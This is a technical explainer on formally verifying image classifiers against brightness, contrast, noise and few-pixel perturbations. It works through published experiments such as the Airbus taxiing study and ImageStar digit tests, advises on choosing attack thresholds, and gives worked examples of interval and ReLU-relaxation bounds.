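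The same method works for contrast. The only input is c, its connection to pixel i has weight xᵢ − μ, and the layer adds the constant μ. Since the weights now depend on the image, each image needs its own modified network. Elboher and colleagues could combine brightness with noise by letting the copied pixels vary within an L∞ ball, but they had no immediate way to combine contrast with noise. Doing so would require multiplying two unknowns, the pixel and c, and verifiers typically support only linear operations.

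Their brightness formula doesn't clip pixel values. A pixel at 0.8 shifted by 0.5 becomes 1.3, which no camera can record. A real camera would record 1, and the certificate doesn't cover that image. To include saturation, one could pass each shifted value z = xᵢ + b through max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), which returns 0 below zero, z between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. Both terms are ReLUs, so verifiers for ReLU networks can handle them, though each pixel then needs up to two more ReLUs.

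### The Airbus runway study

Elboher and colleagues applied these encodings to a prototype that Airbus was developing to recognise objects on the ground while an aircraft taxies. The images come from cameras on real flights, and each is a greyscale crop around one object, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network labels each image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The study covers only this network, which has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and is not intended for operational use. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the researchers tested robustness on those 1,145.

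They tested noise in an L∞ ball of radius ε up to 0.2, uniform shifts with β up to 0.5, and combinations of the two. For contrast changes, they set μ to the mean pixel value, 0.2585, and let c vary between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, with γ from 0.1 to 0.9. They gave the verifier, Marabou, up to 22,500 seconds for each problem and 80 hours for each image. Because the sets for each kind of change are nested, they could deduce about 60% of the verdicts without running Marabou.

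| Change | Setting | Certified | Falsified | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | β = 0.1 | 1,073 (97.8%) | 24 | 0 |
| Uniform shift | β = 0.5 | 958 (87.3%) | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | ε = 0.05 | 235 (21.4%) | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | ε = 0.1 | 14 (1.3%) | 829 | 254 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.1 | 1,103 (96.3%) | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.5 | 839 (73.3%) | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | γ = 0.9 | 241 (21.0%) | 901 | 3 |

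The shift and noise rows add up to 1,097 images and the contrast rows to all 1,145. The published counts leave out timeouts, so we calculate the number of missing verdicts for noise by subtraction. Because of these missing verdicts, the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 21% to 70% at ε = 0.05 and from 1% to 24% at ε = 0.1.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. At equal settings, it could not have been more sensitive to brightness, because the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so only the size of the gap is informative. That ball is also the smallest box that contains the shifts, so trying to prove robustness to uniform brightness by letting each pixel vary independently would have produced 14 certificates instead of 1,073.

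A brightness shift also does more harm when individual pixels can vary. On its own, a shift with β = 0.4 leaves 988 of the 1,097 images certified. When each pixel may also vary by 0.05, adding the same shift cuts the number of certified images from 235 to 69 and raises the number of falsified images from 325 to 533. Cameras produce noise in all lighting, so the combined test is closer to operating conditions than either test alone.

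### Larger changes and other features

A feature neighbourhood is the set of images we get by changing one feature of an image, such as brightness or hue, by any amount from zero to a stated limit. Because it has only one dimension, a verifier can cut it into short pieces and prove each one separately. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early version of this splitting for brightness and contrast, in which the ranges of all pixels are halved at the same time. Every pixel rises in one half and falls in the other, so the two halves cover all uniform shifts but not noise, where one pixel may rise while another falls. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels independently would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

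Choosing the length of the pieces is difficult, because the proof fails if they are too long and takes hours if they are too short. VeeP, the system of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, predicts the best length for the next piece from the speed and outcome of the previous ones. To see how much VeeP could certify, they searched for the smallest change in each feature that fooled the network, then tried to certify all smaller changes.

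On a convolutional network for MNIST, the nearest failure under brightening averaged 0.61, and VeeP certified the whole range in half a minute per image. No useful L∞ certificate could be that large. On AlexNet, a large ImageNet network, the nearest failure averaged 0.42 over ten images. VeeP certified 92% of that range in 130 minutes on eight GPUs, while repeated halving certified 6% in three hours. Hue was harder to certify, and VeeP covered 78% of the range on a smaller version of AlexNet. These ImageNet networks were adversarially trained, meaning they learned from attacked images, so ordinary networks may fail under much smaller changes.

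In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam appear to reach the opposite conclusion to the Airbus study. They tested small networks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using two verifiers and 20 correctly classified images per configuration. Uniform shifts, this time with clipping, produced more counterexamples than L∞ noise. For a convolutional network on the X-rays, the two verifiers together found 23 counterexamples with uniform shifts and 1 with L∞ noise.

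But the shifts were 5 and 10 grey levels, while the L∞ balls had radii of only 1 to 5. A clipped shift of the same size as the radius lies inside the ball, so a classifier that is robust throughout the ball is also robust to that shift. The results show that a shift of 10 levels can be more dangerous than noise of 3 or 5, which matters if scanners drift that much, but they don't show that shifts are more dangerous in general. Uniform shifts also left more cases undecided, even though they have only one free parameter, so a low-dimensional set does not guarantee an easy proof.

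### Attacks with real light

Attackers can also change the lighting of the scene itself. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) surveys attacks that use projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light. Most of these attacks target specific tasks such as traffic-sign recognition. The paper also proposes an attack on vision-language models, which process images together with text. This attack uses a localised light whose shape and colour depend on a small set of parameters.

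An attacker of this kind needn't know the network's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists shadow and laser attacks on sign recognition among the black-box methods, which don't require that knowledge. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes an earlier attack with sunlight and flashlights. Its designers considered only light patterns they could physically produce and improved them with zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only the classifier's outputs to estimate which adjustment would help. The patterns misled sign classifiers in digital tests and in the real world. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes two attacks on traffic lights, one that uses LEDs to create a fake red signal and another that points a laser at the light.

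The brightening rule offers little protection here, because the attacker decides where the light falls. A flashlight spot on the black border of a sign changes pixels that the rule holds fixed. A better set would let every pixel in the exposed area rise by as much as the light source could add, whatever its original intensity. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks often need larger changes than digital ones to work across different viewing angles and lighting, so the allowance may have to be large. The set is still only a model, so a certificate doesn't remove the need for outdoor tests. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) cites experiments with stickers on signs in which synthetic transformations failed to capture the complexity of real surroundings.

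### Matching the question to the threat model

If more than one threat model seems plausible, it makes sense to start with the largest set the verifier can handle, because a certificate for that set also covers every set inside it. If the proof fails and the counterexample is a speckled image that no light could produce, it makes sense to repeat the test with a coherent model. A plausible counterexample is a reason to repair the network.

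Some questions need no brightness rule. Dead or stuck pixels can take any value but are few, so the natural limit is on how many pixels change. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses verification for this L0 threat model, in which the attacker may alter a fixed number of pixels by any amount.

| Deployment question | Threat model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network tolerate a constant offset in brightness? | uniform shift, with clipping | ignores local glare and shadow |
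| Does it tolerate a change in exposure or contrast? | scaling around μ, with μ = 0 for exposure | needs a modified network for each image |
| Does a shadow with a known outline change the output? | one shared dimming factor inside the outline | needs a new proof for each outline |
| Does a shadow of unknown shape change it? | each pixel independently between (1 − S)xᵢ and xᵢ | includes speckled images, so false alarms are likely |
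| Do highlights matter once they saturate? | brightening of pixels above τ | holds all darker pixels fixed |
| Can someone mislead it with a flashlight or projector? | every pixel in the exposed area may rise, up to the strength of the source | requires a guess at area and strength |
| Does sensor noise change the output? | small L∞ ball | covers only small shifts in lighting |
| Do a few faulty pixels change it? | L0 limit on the number of pixels | excludes any change to the whole image |
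| Which of two verifiers proves more? | a published brightness rule, with the same networks and images | carries no information about real lighting |

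## Choosing the threshold, the number of pixels and the width

The threshold in a brightness attack determines which pixels qualify to be changed. By default the attack may change all of them, but some experimenters set a cap, such as five pixels per image. The width δ limits how much each pixel's value may change.

### The ImageStar digit experiment

Tran and colleagues designed their near-blackout rule for an experiment on digits, in which they varied the threshold and the width. They trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network on MNIST, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. They attacked 100 correctly classified images at thresholds of 250, 245 and 240, which selected an average of 15, 21 and 25 of the 784 pixels per image. The widths were 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015, so a pixel of 255 had to end up at or below about 1.3, 2.6 or 3.8.

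They ran two verifiers at each of the nine settings: the approximate version of their ImageStar method and their own implementation of the polytope method from DeepPoly, an earlier tool. Each cell below gives the percentage of images certified by the polytope method, then by ImageStar.

| Network | Threshold | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 86 / 87 | 84 / 87 | 83 / 87 |
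| Small | 245 | 77 / 78 | 72 / 78 | 70 / 77 |
| Small | 240 | 72 / 73 | 67 / 72 | 65 / 71 |
| Medium | 250 | 86 / 99 | 73 / 99 | 65 / 99 |
| Medium | 245 | 74 / 95 | 58 / 95 | 46 / 95 |
| Medium | 240 | 69 / 90 | 49 / 89 | 38 / 88 |
| Large | 250 | 90 / 99 | 83 / 99 | out of memory / 99 |
| Large | 245 | 91 / 100 | 75 / 100 | out of memory / 100 |
| Large | 240 | 81 / 99 | out of memory / 99 | out of memory / 99 |

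The next table gives the verification times in seconds, in the same order. They appear to be totals for all 100 images, because verifying a single image of a 0 took less than a second with either method on the small network.

| Network | Threshold | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 11 / 16 | 18 / 28 | 26 / 53 |
| Small | 245 | 15 / 19 | 25 / 41 | 39 / 86 |
| Small | 240 | 18 / 26 | 34 / 64 | 54 / 119 |
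| Medium | 250 | 214 / 52 | 627 / 257 | 1,216 / 749 |
| Medium | 245 | 233 / 69 | 931 / 296 | 2,062 / 1,168 |
| Medium | 240 | 302 / 103 | 1,451 / 705 | 3,148 / 2,462 |
| Large | 250 | 917 / 67 | 5,221 / 232 | – / 489 |
| Large | 245 | 1,421 / 105 | 6,491 / 353 | – / 1,053 |
| Large | 240 | 1,872 / 123 | – / 477 | – / 1,523 |

Tran and colleagues also tried a zonotope method, which proved nothing. It took 93 seconds on the image of a 0, compared with 0.3 seconds for the polytope method and 0.74 for ImageStar.

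In this experiment, the width δ affects the verifier's results more than the network's robustness. On the medium network at a threshold of 250, the number of images the polytope method certifies falls from 86 to 65 as δ triples. But ImageStar certified 99 images at the largest δ, and the sets for smaller widths lie inside the set for the largest, so at least 99 images are robust at every width. At most one of the 21 lost certificates can therefore be due to a real failure of the network.

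The threshold affects the network more. Near-blackout darkening allows only images within four grey levels of the blacked-out image, so the verdict depends mainly on how the network classifies that image. Lowering the threshold blacks out more of the digit. On the small network at δ = 0.005, ImageStar's count falls from 87 to 73 as the threshold goes from 250 to 240. The published tables don't separate falsified images from unknown ones, so they don't show how many of the missing images are real failures.

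Tran and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more robust than shallow ones. The digit results are weak evidence for this, because there is only one network of each size and the networks also differ in accuracy.

### Why the large network scores 99, 100 and 99

As the threshold fell, ImageStar certified 99, then 100, then 99 images at each of the three widths. The count can rise because near-blackout sets at different thresholds are not nested.

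Suppose a stroke contains pixels with values 253, 247, 252, 248 and 251. At a threshold of 250, the attack blacks out the first, third and fifth, leaving a dotted line. At 245, it blacks out all five, but the dimmer pixels along the edges of the stroke still show its outline. A network could therefore misread the stroke at 250 but recognise it at 245.

Tran and colleagues don't explain the pattern or identify the uncertified images, so this is only one possible explanation. The verifier may instead have been too imprecise to certify a robust image. That seems less likely, because verifiers usually become more precise as the input set shrinks, but the count at 250 was still 99 when δ was a third as large. The pattern depends on only one image in 100.

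### A fixed threshold gives each image a different test

An average of 15 attacked pixels can hide large differences between images. A thick, dark digit may have dozens of pixels above the threshold, while a faint one may have none and so pass the robustness test automatically.

Images with no attacked pixel pass automatically, which inflates the result. If 30 of 100 images have no attacked pixel and the verifier certifies 56 of the other 70, the reported rate is 86%, but the rate among images the attack can change is only 80%.

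Under the brightening rule, a pixel already at the maximum of 255 counts as attacked but cannot change. An image whose attacked pixels are all at 255 therefore also passes automatically, however many there are. Counting the movable pixels, meaning the attacked pixels whose range contains more than one value, is more informative.

Whole grey levels cause a further problem, which appears in Tran and colleagues' comparison with ERAN on colour photographs. The threshold there is 1 − δ and the images store whole levels from 0 to 255, so we can work out the lowest level that qualifies at each δ. The table shows how many of the 48 correctly classified images each tool certified.

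| δ | Lowest qualifying level | Certified by ERAN | Certified by ImageStar | Time in seconds, ERAN / ImageStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 254 | 48 | 48 | 115 / 78 |
| 0.008 | 253 | 46 | 47 | 122 / 155 |
| 0.01 | 253 | 46 | 47 | 123 / 154 |
| 0.012 | 252 | 44 | 46 | 130 / 454 |
| 0.015 | 252 | 44 | 46 | 129 / 468 |

The five settings amount to only three different tests. At δ = 0.008 and δ = 0.01, the same pixel values qualify and may rise over the same range, so the input sets are identical. The same is true of 0.012 and 0.015. This is why the certified counts are equal within each pair and the times nearly match. At δ = 0.005, only values of 254 can change, and they can rise by just one level, so the perfect score there is weak evidence of the network's robustness.

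For colour images, the threshold can apply to each channel separately or to the whole pixel. In the ERAN comparison each channel qualifies separately, so a red pixel of (254, 40, 40) can change in its red channel. Hashemi and colleagues require all three channels to exceed 150, which excludes this pixel. Their rule mostly selects white and pale grey areas and would miss a bright red traffic light.

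### Fixed counts, percentages and percentiles

We can fix the number of attacked pixels instead of the threshold, for example by attacking the 20 brightest in each image. We can also attack a fixed percentage of the pixels, or set the threshold at a percentile of each image's intensities.

The 4 by 4 example image in the benchmark by Pal and colleagues shows how the selection methods differ. It has 13 pixels above 150, four of them at 255. Suppose we also have a copy taken at half the exposure, so every intensity is halved. In the table, we apply each selection method to both versions and then let the selected pixels brighten up to the maximum.

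| Selection | Original image | Half exposure |
|---|---|---|
| all pixels above 150 | 13 attacked, 9 movable | none attacked |
| the 4 brightest pixels | 4 attacked, none movable | 4 attacked, each can rise by half the scale |
| the brightest 25% | 4 attacked, none movable | 4 attacked, each can rise by half the scale |

With a fixed threshold, the underexposed copy passes automatically. With a fixed count or percentage, the number of attacked pixels stays the same but the range changes from zero to half the scale. To make the tests comparable, we would also have to limit the rise in brightness, for example to 10 grey levels, or less if a pixel reaches the maximum first.

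A fixed count of four pixels and a percentage of 25% are the same on this image because it has 16 pixels. In a 64 by 84 image, four pixels are less than 0.1%, while 25% is 1,344 pixels. A percentage is therefore better for comparing results across resolutions, and a fixed count for keeping the verifier's workload constant.

Ties complicate all three alternatives. If we ask for the three brightest pixels in the example, we must choose three of the four at 255. A percentile threshold avoids this choice by including every pixel at the threshold, so we attack all four. On MNIST, where much of each image is black, the percentile can fall within the background. The threshold is then zero and every pixel qualifies.

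A fixed threshold makes sense when a particular intensity has physical meaning, such as the level at which a sensor saturates. If the aim is to measure how much the network depends on the brightest parts of each image, regardless of exposure, a relative threshold makes more sense.

### How a cap selects pixels

Pal and colleagues capped their slight darkening attack at one to five pixels and ran it on 100 random digit images. Their threshold of 150 is low enough that much of a typical stroke qualifies, so the cap limits the attack far more than the threshold does. They don't say how they chose which qualifying pixels to attack, but the benchmark's specification files list bounds for every pixel, so anyone reusing a file can see which ones they chose.

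The simplest program would scan the image row by row and stop when it reached the cap. This is reproducible, but it always attacks the top of the digit. In a street scene it would probably attack the sky and leave the road untouched. A column-by-column scan would attack the left side instead.

Hashemi and colleagues choose at random from the qualifying pixels, which avoids this bias. But each draw gives a different input set, so reproducing a result requires the random seed or the list of pixels. Repeating the test with several draws also helps, because a single draw may miss the part of the image that matters.

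A third option is to rank the qualifying pixels by their effect on the network's scores and attack the most influential. This is a harder test at the same cap, though the ranking may not find the most damaging set of pixels. Comparisons between networks are also less direct, because each network is attacked on its own set.

Whatever the method, results at different caps are easier to compare if each selection contains the smaller ones. We can put the qualifying pixels of each image in one random order, then attack the first pixel, the first two and so on. If the rule lets pixels keep their original values, as slight darkening does, a certificate at five pixels then also covers the smaller caps. If we instead draw new pixels at each cap, the certified share can rise with the cap because the later draw happened to pick pixels that are easier to certify.

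### Attackers who choose the pixels

A certificate for five pixels selected in advance does not cover an attacker who can choose any five. If 25 pixels qualify, the certificate covers only one of the 53,130 ways to choose five of them. The standard L0 attacker is stronger still, because it can choose any five of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which gives about 2.4 trillion choices, and set each to any intensity. It can turn a black background pixel white, which an attacker restricted to bright pixels cannot do.

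*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) studies attackers who may change up to t pixels. Its definition also covers attackers between these two extremes, because it can limit changes to a subset of pixels and give each pixel its own range. For brightening with a cap of five, the subset would contain the qualifying pixels, and each could take any value from xᵢ to 1. Near-blackout darkening doesn't fit directly, because an unselected pixel keeps its original value, which lies outside the attacked range. We would have to widen the range to run from 0 to xᵢ.

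With only 25 qualifying pixels, the easiest approach is to certify the box in which all 25 may vary. If that fails, we can divide the pixels into six groups. Any five changed pixels belong to at most five groups, so at least one group stays unchanged. We can therefore cover all 53,130 choices of five pixels by certifying six boxes, each of which fixes one group and lets the other 20 or 21 pixels vary.

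CoVerD, an existing verifier that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen improve, applies a similar idea to whole images. It builds larger sets of up to 200 pixels so that any t pixels lie together in at least one set. It then tries to certify each set and splits those that fail into smaller ones. Even so, the hardest benchmarks allow only three to six changed pixels, depending on the network, with a time limit of five hours per image on eight GPUs.

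The proof can be improved by using the cap on how many pixels the attacker may change. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.9 and brightening each of four pixels could reduce that lead by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A box analysis adds all four and gets 1.1, so it cannot certify the image. If the attacker may change only two pixels, the largest possible reduction is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which is less than the lead, so the image is safe. This calculation made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on sets where the network was robust, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.16.

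The calculation alone often loses too much precision in the later layers. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it on an attack that may change any single pixel. For one small convolutional MNIST network, an exact verifier had shown that 95 of 98 images were robust, but the new bounds alone certified only 36. For a larger network, they certified none of the 94 robust images.

### Measuring the size of an input set

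The size of an input set affects how hard a test is for the network and how much computation the proof takes. The simplest measure of size is the number of free dimensions, or values that can vary independently. A greyscale pixel contributes one, and a colour pixel contributes three if its channels vary separately, so Hashemi and colleagues count dimensions by multiplying the number of attacked pixels by the number of channels. A coefficient shared by all pixels contributes one in total.

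We also need the range of each dimension. For near-blackout darkening with δ = 0.015, a pixel that starts at 255 has a range of 0.015 on the 0–1 scale. For slight darkening, the range is about 0.004. For an L∞ ball of radius 0.01, the range is 0.02 for most pixels, since their values can go up or down.

The volume of a box, which is the product of its ranges, is a poor measure for comparing tests with different numbers of pixels because it depends on the intensity scale. At δ = 0.01, a pixel at maximum intensity has a range of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale and 2.55 on the 0–255 scale. Adding ten such pixels divides the volume by 10²⁰ on the first scale and multiplies it by about 11,600 on the second.

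Volume can be misleading even when the number of dimensions is fixed. Suppose an attacker may brighten any five of 25 pixels. If each pixel's rise is written as a fraction of the most it could rise, the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed images is the set of images whose 25 fractions add up to at most five. We calculate from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's formula that this set has about one 57-millionth of the volume of the full box. Dropping the separate upper limit on each pixel and keeping only the limit on the sum increases the volume by about 10%.

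That small increase in volume can make robustness much harder to prove. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three shapes on random subsets of up to 200 pixels, with 500 subsets for each setting. For every t above one, the analysis proved far less with the shape that has no individual limits than with the exact convex set. For t above four, it proved less with that shape than with the full box, although the box had a much larger volume when many pixels could vary. Without individual limits, the analysis has to consider putting the whole change into the single most damaging pixel. In the example with a lead of 0.9, it would count the reduction of 0.5 twice and fail.

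The sum of a box's ranges is a more useful single figure. With 25 pixels near 255 and δ = 0.015, the sum is about 0.375. If no weight in a first-layer neuron is larger than 2 in absolute value, the neuron's input can vary by at most 0.75. An L∞ ball of radius 0.01 on all 784 pixels has a sum of up to 15.7, about 42 times as large. The sum does not account for the attacked pixels' weights, so it only roughly indicates the difficulty.

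### Why input size limits verification

Tran and colleagues argue that the size of the input set affects verification more than any other factor, but that researchers have concentrated on network size instead. They believe every existing method, including their own, scales to large networks only when the input set is small.

Their results on photographs support this. In one of the bell pepper tests on VGG19, doubling the length of the line segment increased the exact analysis time from 234 to 1,770 seconds and the approximate analysis time from 72 to 197 seconds, with the same network, image and number of free dimensions. But on the similar network VGG16, doubling the segment left both times almost unchanged at around a minute. A larger set probably takes longer to analyze only when it makes additional ReLUs uncertain, meaning that their inputs can be either positive or negative.

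An exact analysis must split the set in two at each uncertain ReLU. An approximate analysis keeps one set but adds a variable each time, which needs its own array of numbers. Tran and colleagues estimate that 100 uncertain ReLUs in the first ReLU layer of VGG19 would produce a set that takes about 2.4 GB to store. The approximation also becomes looser with each uncertain ReLU, so a larger input set can change the result from certified to "unknown" even if the computer has enough memory.

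Attacks are therefore kept small partly because the tools can't handle larger ones. Hashemi and colleagues report that the method in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group, failed on the larger numbers of attacked pixels in their new tests. Its deterministic analysis ran out of time or memory. They replaced that step with one based on sampling, and the new method gives a probabilistic guarantee, as the earlier one did.

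### Choosing a grid of settings

Most of the work of choosing settings can happen before any verifier runs, because counting pixels is cheap.

1. Decide which quantity the test is about. For sensor saturation, start with the saturation level as the threshold. To compare a new verifier with an old one, copy the published settings exactly.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the attacked and movable pixels in every image. Discard thresholds that leave many images without a movable pixel, and those that select the same grey levels as another threshold.
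3. Space the remaining thresholds by pixel count. Medians of 5, 20 and 80 movable pixels give a wider spread than the averages of 15, 21 and 25 in the digit experiment.
4. Choose widths in grey levels, starting from one level and doubling. Stop where the altered images no longer clearly belong to their original class, and look at the most extreme ones to check.
5. Run every combination on about ten images that are not part of the final test. If the verifier certifies everything, add harder settings. If it returns only "unknown", add easier ones or use a more precise verifier.
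6. Fix the grid before running the final test, so that nobody can choose settings that flatter the network.

When the sets are nested, starting with the largest saves work because a certificate for it also covers the smaller ones. Near-blackout sets are nested in δ, so Tran and colleagues could have started at δ = 0.015. On the medium network, ImageStar certified 282 of the 300 cases at that width, which would have left only 18 to repeat at the two smaller widths. This would have saved at most about a quarter of the total time, because the largest width took the other three quarters. Slight-darkening sets are also nested in the threshold, and the lowest threshold gives the largest set, so it should come first.

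The following facts make the result possible to interpret and repeat:

- the full formula for the allowed range, the intensity scale, and whether pixels exactly at the threshold qualify
- how the experimenters chose the images, and how many the network classified correctly before the attack
- the minimum, median and maximum number of movable pixels per image, and the number of free dimensions
- how many images had no movable pixel, with their automatic passes listed separately
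- for a capped attack, the method of selecting pixels and the random seed, or the list of pixels itself
- the numbers certified, falsified and unknown at every setting, including settings where the verifier ran out of time or memory
- the time limit, the total time and the hardware

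## Settling one image by search or proof

The lead of the correct class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. A classifier is robust on a brightness set if the lead stays above zero for every image in the set, so the task is to find the smallest lead. The lead on any image we try from the set is an upper limit on the smallest lead, and a proof gives a lower limit. The original image is falsified if the upper limit is zero or below, and certified if the lower limit is above zero.

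### Searching inside the box

If the lead were a linear function of the pixels, we could find the worst image without searching. Each pixel would contribute its intensity times a fixed weight, so we could choose its worst value separately. We would make pixels with positive weights as dark as the rule allows, and those with negative weights as bright as it allows.

For example, suppose the lead is 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 1, and the brightening rule lets x₁ range from 0.98 to 1 and x₂ from 0.92 to 1. The original image has a lead of 0.32. The worst image keeps x₁ at 0.98 and raises x₂ to 1, which gives a lead of −0.08. This image is a corner of the box because every pixel is at one end of its range. A box with 84 attacked pixels has about 2 × 10²⁵ corners, but we can find the worst one from the signs of the weights without checking the others.

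This no longer works once the network contains ReLUs. Suppose a pixel can range from 0.8 to 1 and the lead is max(0, x − 0.9) + max(0, 0.9 − x) − 0.05. The lead is 0.05 at both ends of the range but −0.05 at x = 0.9, so even testing every corner would miss this failure.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which Anderson and colleagues use in Charon:

1. Start from an image in the set.
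2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the lead.
3. Move each pixel a short distance in the direction that lowers the lead.
4. If a pixel has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the lead reaches zero or the step limit runs out.

We can try this on a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. Both pixels of the original image are at 0.8 and may brighten up to 1. The network computes

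z₁ = 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 17 and z₂ = 10x₁ − 10x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 1.6

where y is the lead. It is 1.6 for the original image. Suppose the search starts at (0.85, 0.82), where the lead is 1.3. Raising x₁ lowers the lead there, and so does lowering x₂. A step of 0.05 gives (0.90, 0.77), and the projection returns the second pixel to 0.80. The lead is now 0.6, and further steps don't reduce it. The search has found no failure, but it has shown that the smallest lead is at most 0.6.

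The gradient only describes the network near the current image, so a search can get stuck where every small step raises the lead. Restarting from several random images helps. For near-blackout darkening, the starting images must be close to the blacked-out image, because the original isn't in the set. If all the attacked pixels share one coefficient, the search adjusts that coefficient instead of the individual pixels.

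### Interval bounds on the small network

The simplest proof calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. With both pixels between 0.8 and 1, z₁ ranges from 8 + 8 − 17 = −1 to 10 + 10 − 17 = 3, and z₂ ranges from 8 − 10 = −2 to 10 − 8 = 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lead is therefore at least 0 − 2 + 1.6 = −0.4.

This lower limit is negative, so the verdict is unknown. The calculation combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, but no image produces both. The only image with h₂ = 2 is (1, 0.8), where h₁ = 1.

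### Tighter bounds on the ReLUs

A more precise proof records how h₁ and h₂ depend on the pixels. This is difficult because a ReLU's graph bends at zero. A relaxation replaces the graph with a simpler region that contains it, so the rest of the calculation can use linear inequalities.

If the input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the smallest convex region around the graph is a triangle. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it with three inequalities:

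h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

To find a lower limit on the lead in our network, we need a lower bound on h₁ and an upper bound on h₂. The triangle gives h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1, which equals 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 1. It also says that h₁ is at least 0 and at least z₁, so h₁ is at least the average of the two, 0.5z₁, which equals 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 8.5. When we combine these bounds, x₁ cancels:

y ≥ (5x₁ + 5x₂ − 8.5) − (5x₁ − 5x₂ + 1) + 1.6 = 10x₂ − 7.9 ≥ 0.1

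The network is therefore robust on the whole set. The true smallest lead lies between the 0.1 from this proof and the 0.6 from the search.

Other verifiers use looser regions. Zonotope methods use a parallelogram, whose lower side has the same slope as its upper side. DeepPoly keeps the upper side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides. All three methods give the same upper bound on h₂ here, so their results differ only because their lower bounds on h₁ differ.

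| Method | Lower bound on h₁ | Guaranteed lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | −0.4 | unknown |
| Polytope | either 0 or z₁ | −0.4 | unknown |
| Zonotope | 0.75z₁ | −0.15 | unknown |
| Triangle | both 0 and z₁ | 0.1 | certified |
| Exact analysis | h₁ itself | 0.6 | certified |

The tie between intervals and the polytope method is a coincidence of these weights.

We could also keep a single lower bound but choose its slope well. A slope of 0.5 gives the same lead as the triangle. α-CROWN uses this idea, adjusting the slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the method by its developers.

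### ImageStars

For a real image, a verifier must track thousands of such quantities at once. Tran and colleagues do this with ImageStars. Each ImageStar has a fixed starting image, called the anchor, and a set of noise images, called generators. In the two-pixel example, the anchor is (0.8, 0.8), the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and linear inequalities keep each generator's coefficient between 0 and 0.2.

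A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the pixels and adds a constant, the bias. This operation is linear apart from the bias, so the verifier applies the filter to the anchor and each generator but adds the bias only to the anchor. The inequalities stay the same, and the new ImageStar contains exactly the outputs that the layer can produce. The verifier handles fully connected, average pooling and batch normalisation layers the same way.

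For example, a 2 by 2 patch has 0 and 4 + α in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row, where α ranges from −2 to 2. The filter has weights 1 and 1 in the top row, −1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a bias of −1. The output's anchor is 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and its generator is 1, so the output is 1 + α.

An exact analysis may have to split the set at a ReLU layer. The value 1 + α is positive when α is above −1 and negative when α is below −1, so the analysis creates two ImageStars. One adds the inequality α ≥ −1 and keeps the value, while the other adds α ≤ −1 and replaces the value with zero.

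Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, can also cause a split. The largest value in the original patch is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1. In a 2 by 2 patch, up to four values could be the largest, so a layer with a 14 by 14 output could in principle produce 4¹⁹⁶, or about 10¹¹⁸, separate sets. The number is usually far smaller because most patches have a clear maximum.

On the two-pixel network, exact analysis splits the set into four pieces, whose smallest leads are 0.6, 0.6, 1.6 and 1.6. The true minimum is therefore 0.6, which is also the lowest lead the search found.

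When the network fails, exact analysis can also return the complete set of counterexamples, whereas a search finds them one at a time. The coefficients keep the same meaning through every layer, so an inequality that picks out the wrong outputs also picks out the input images that cause them.

To avoid splitting, the approximate version of ImageStar introduces a new coefficient β for each uncertain value. For a ReLU, the triangle's three inequalities limit β. For the max-pooling patch, Tran and colleagues' method requires β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. These limits are looser than necessary, because at α = −2 the largest value is 3 but they allow β up to 6. Replacing the last inequality with β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α would be valid and remove this error.

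### Solving only some of the linear programs

Whether a value needs a split or a triangle depends on its range. Finding the exact range means solving two linear programs, one to minimise the value and one to maximise it, subject to the inequalities. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per program, doing this for every value in a 224 by 224 by 32 ImageStar would take about 10 hours.

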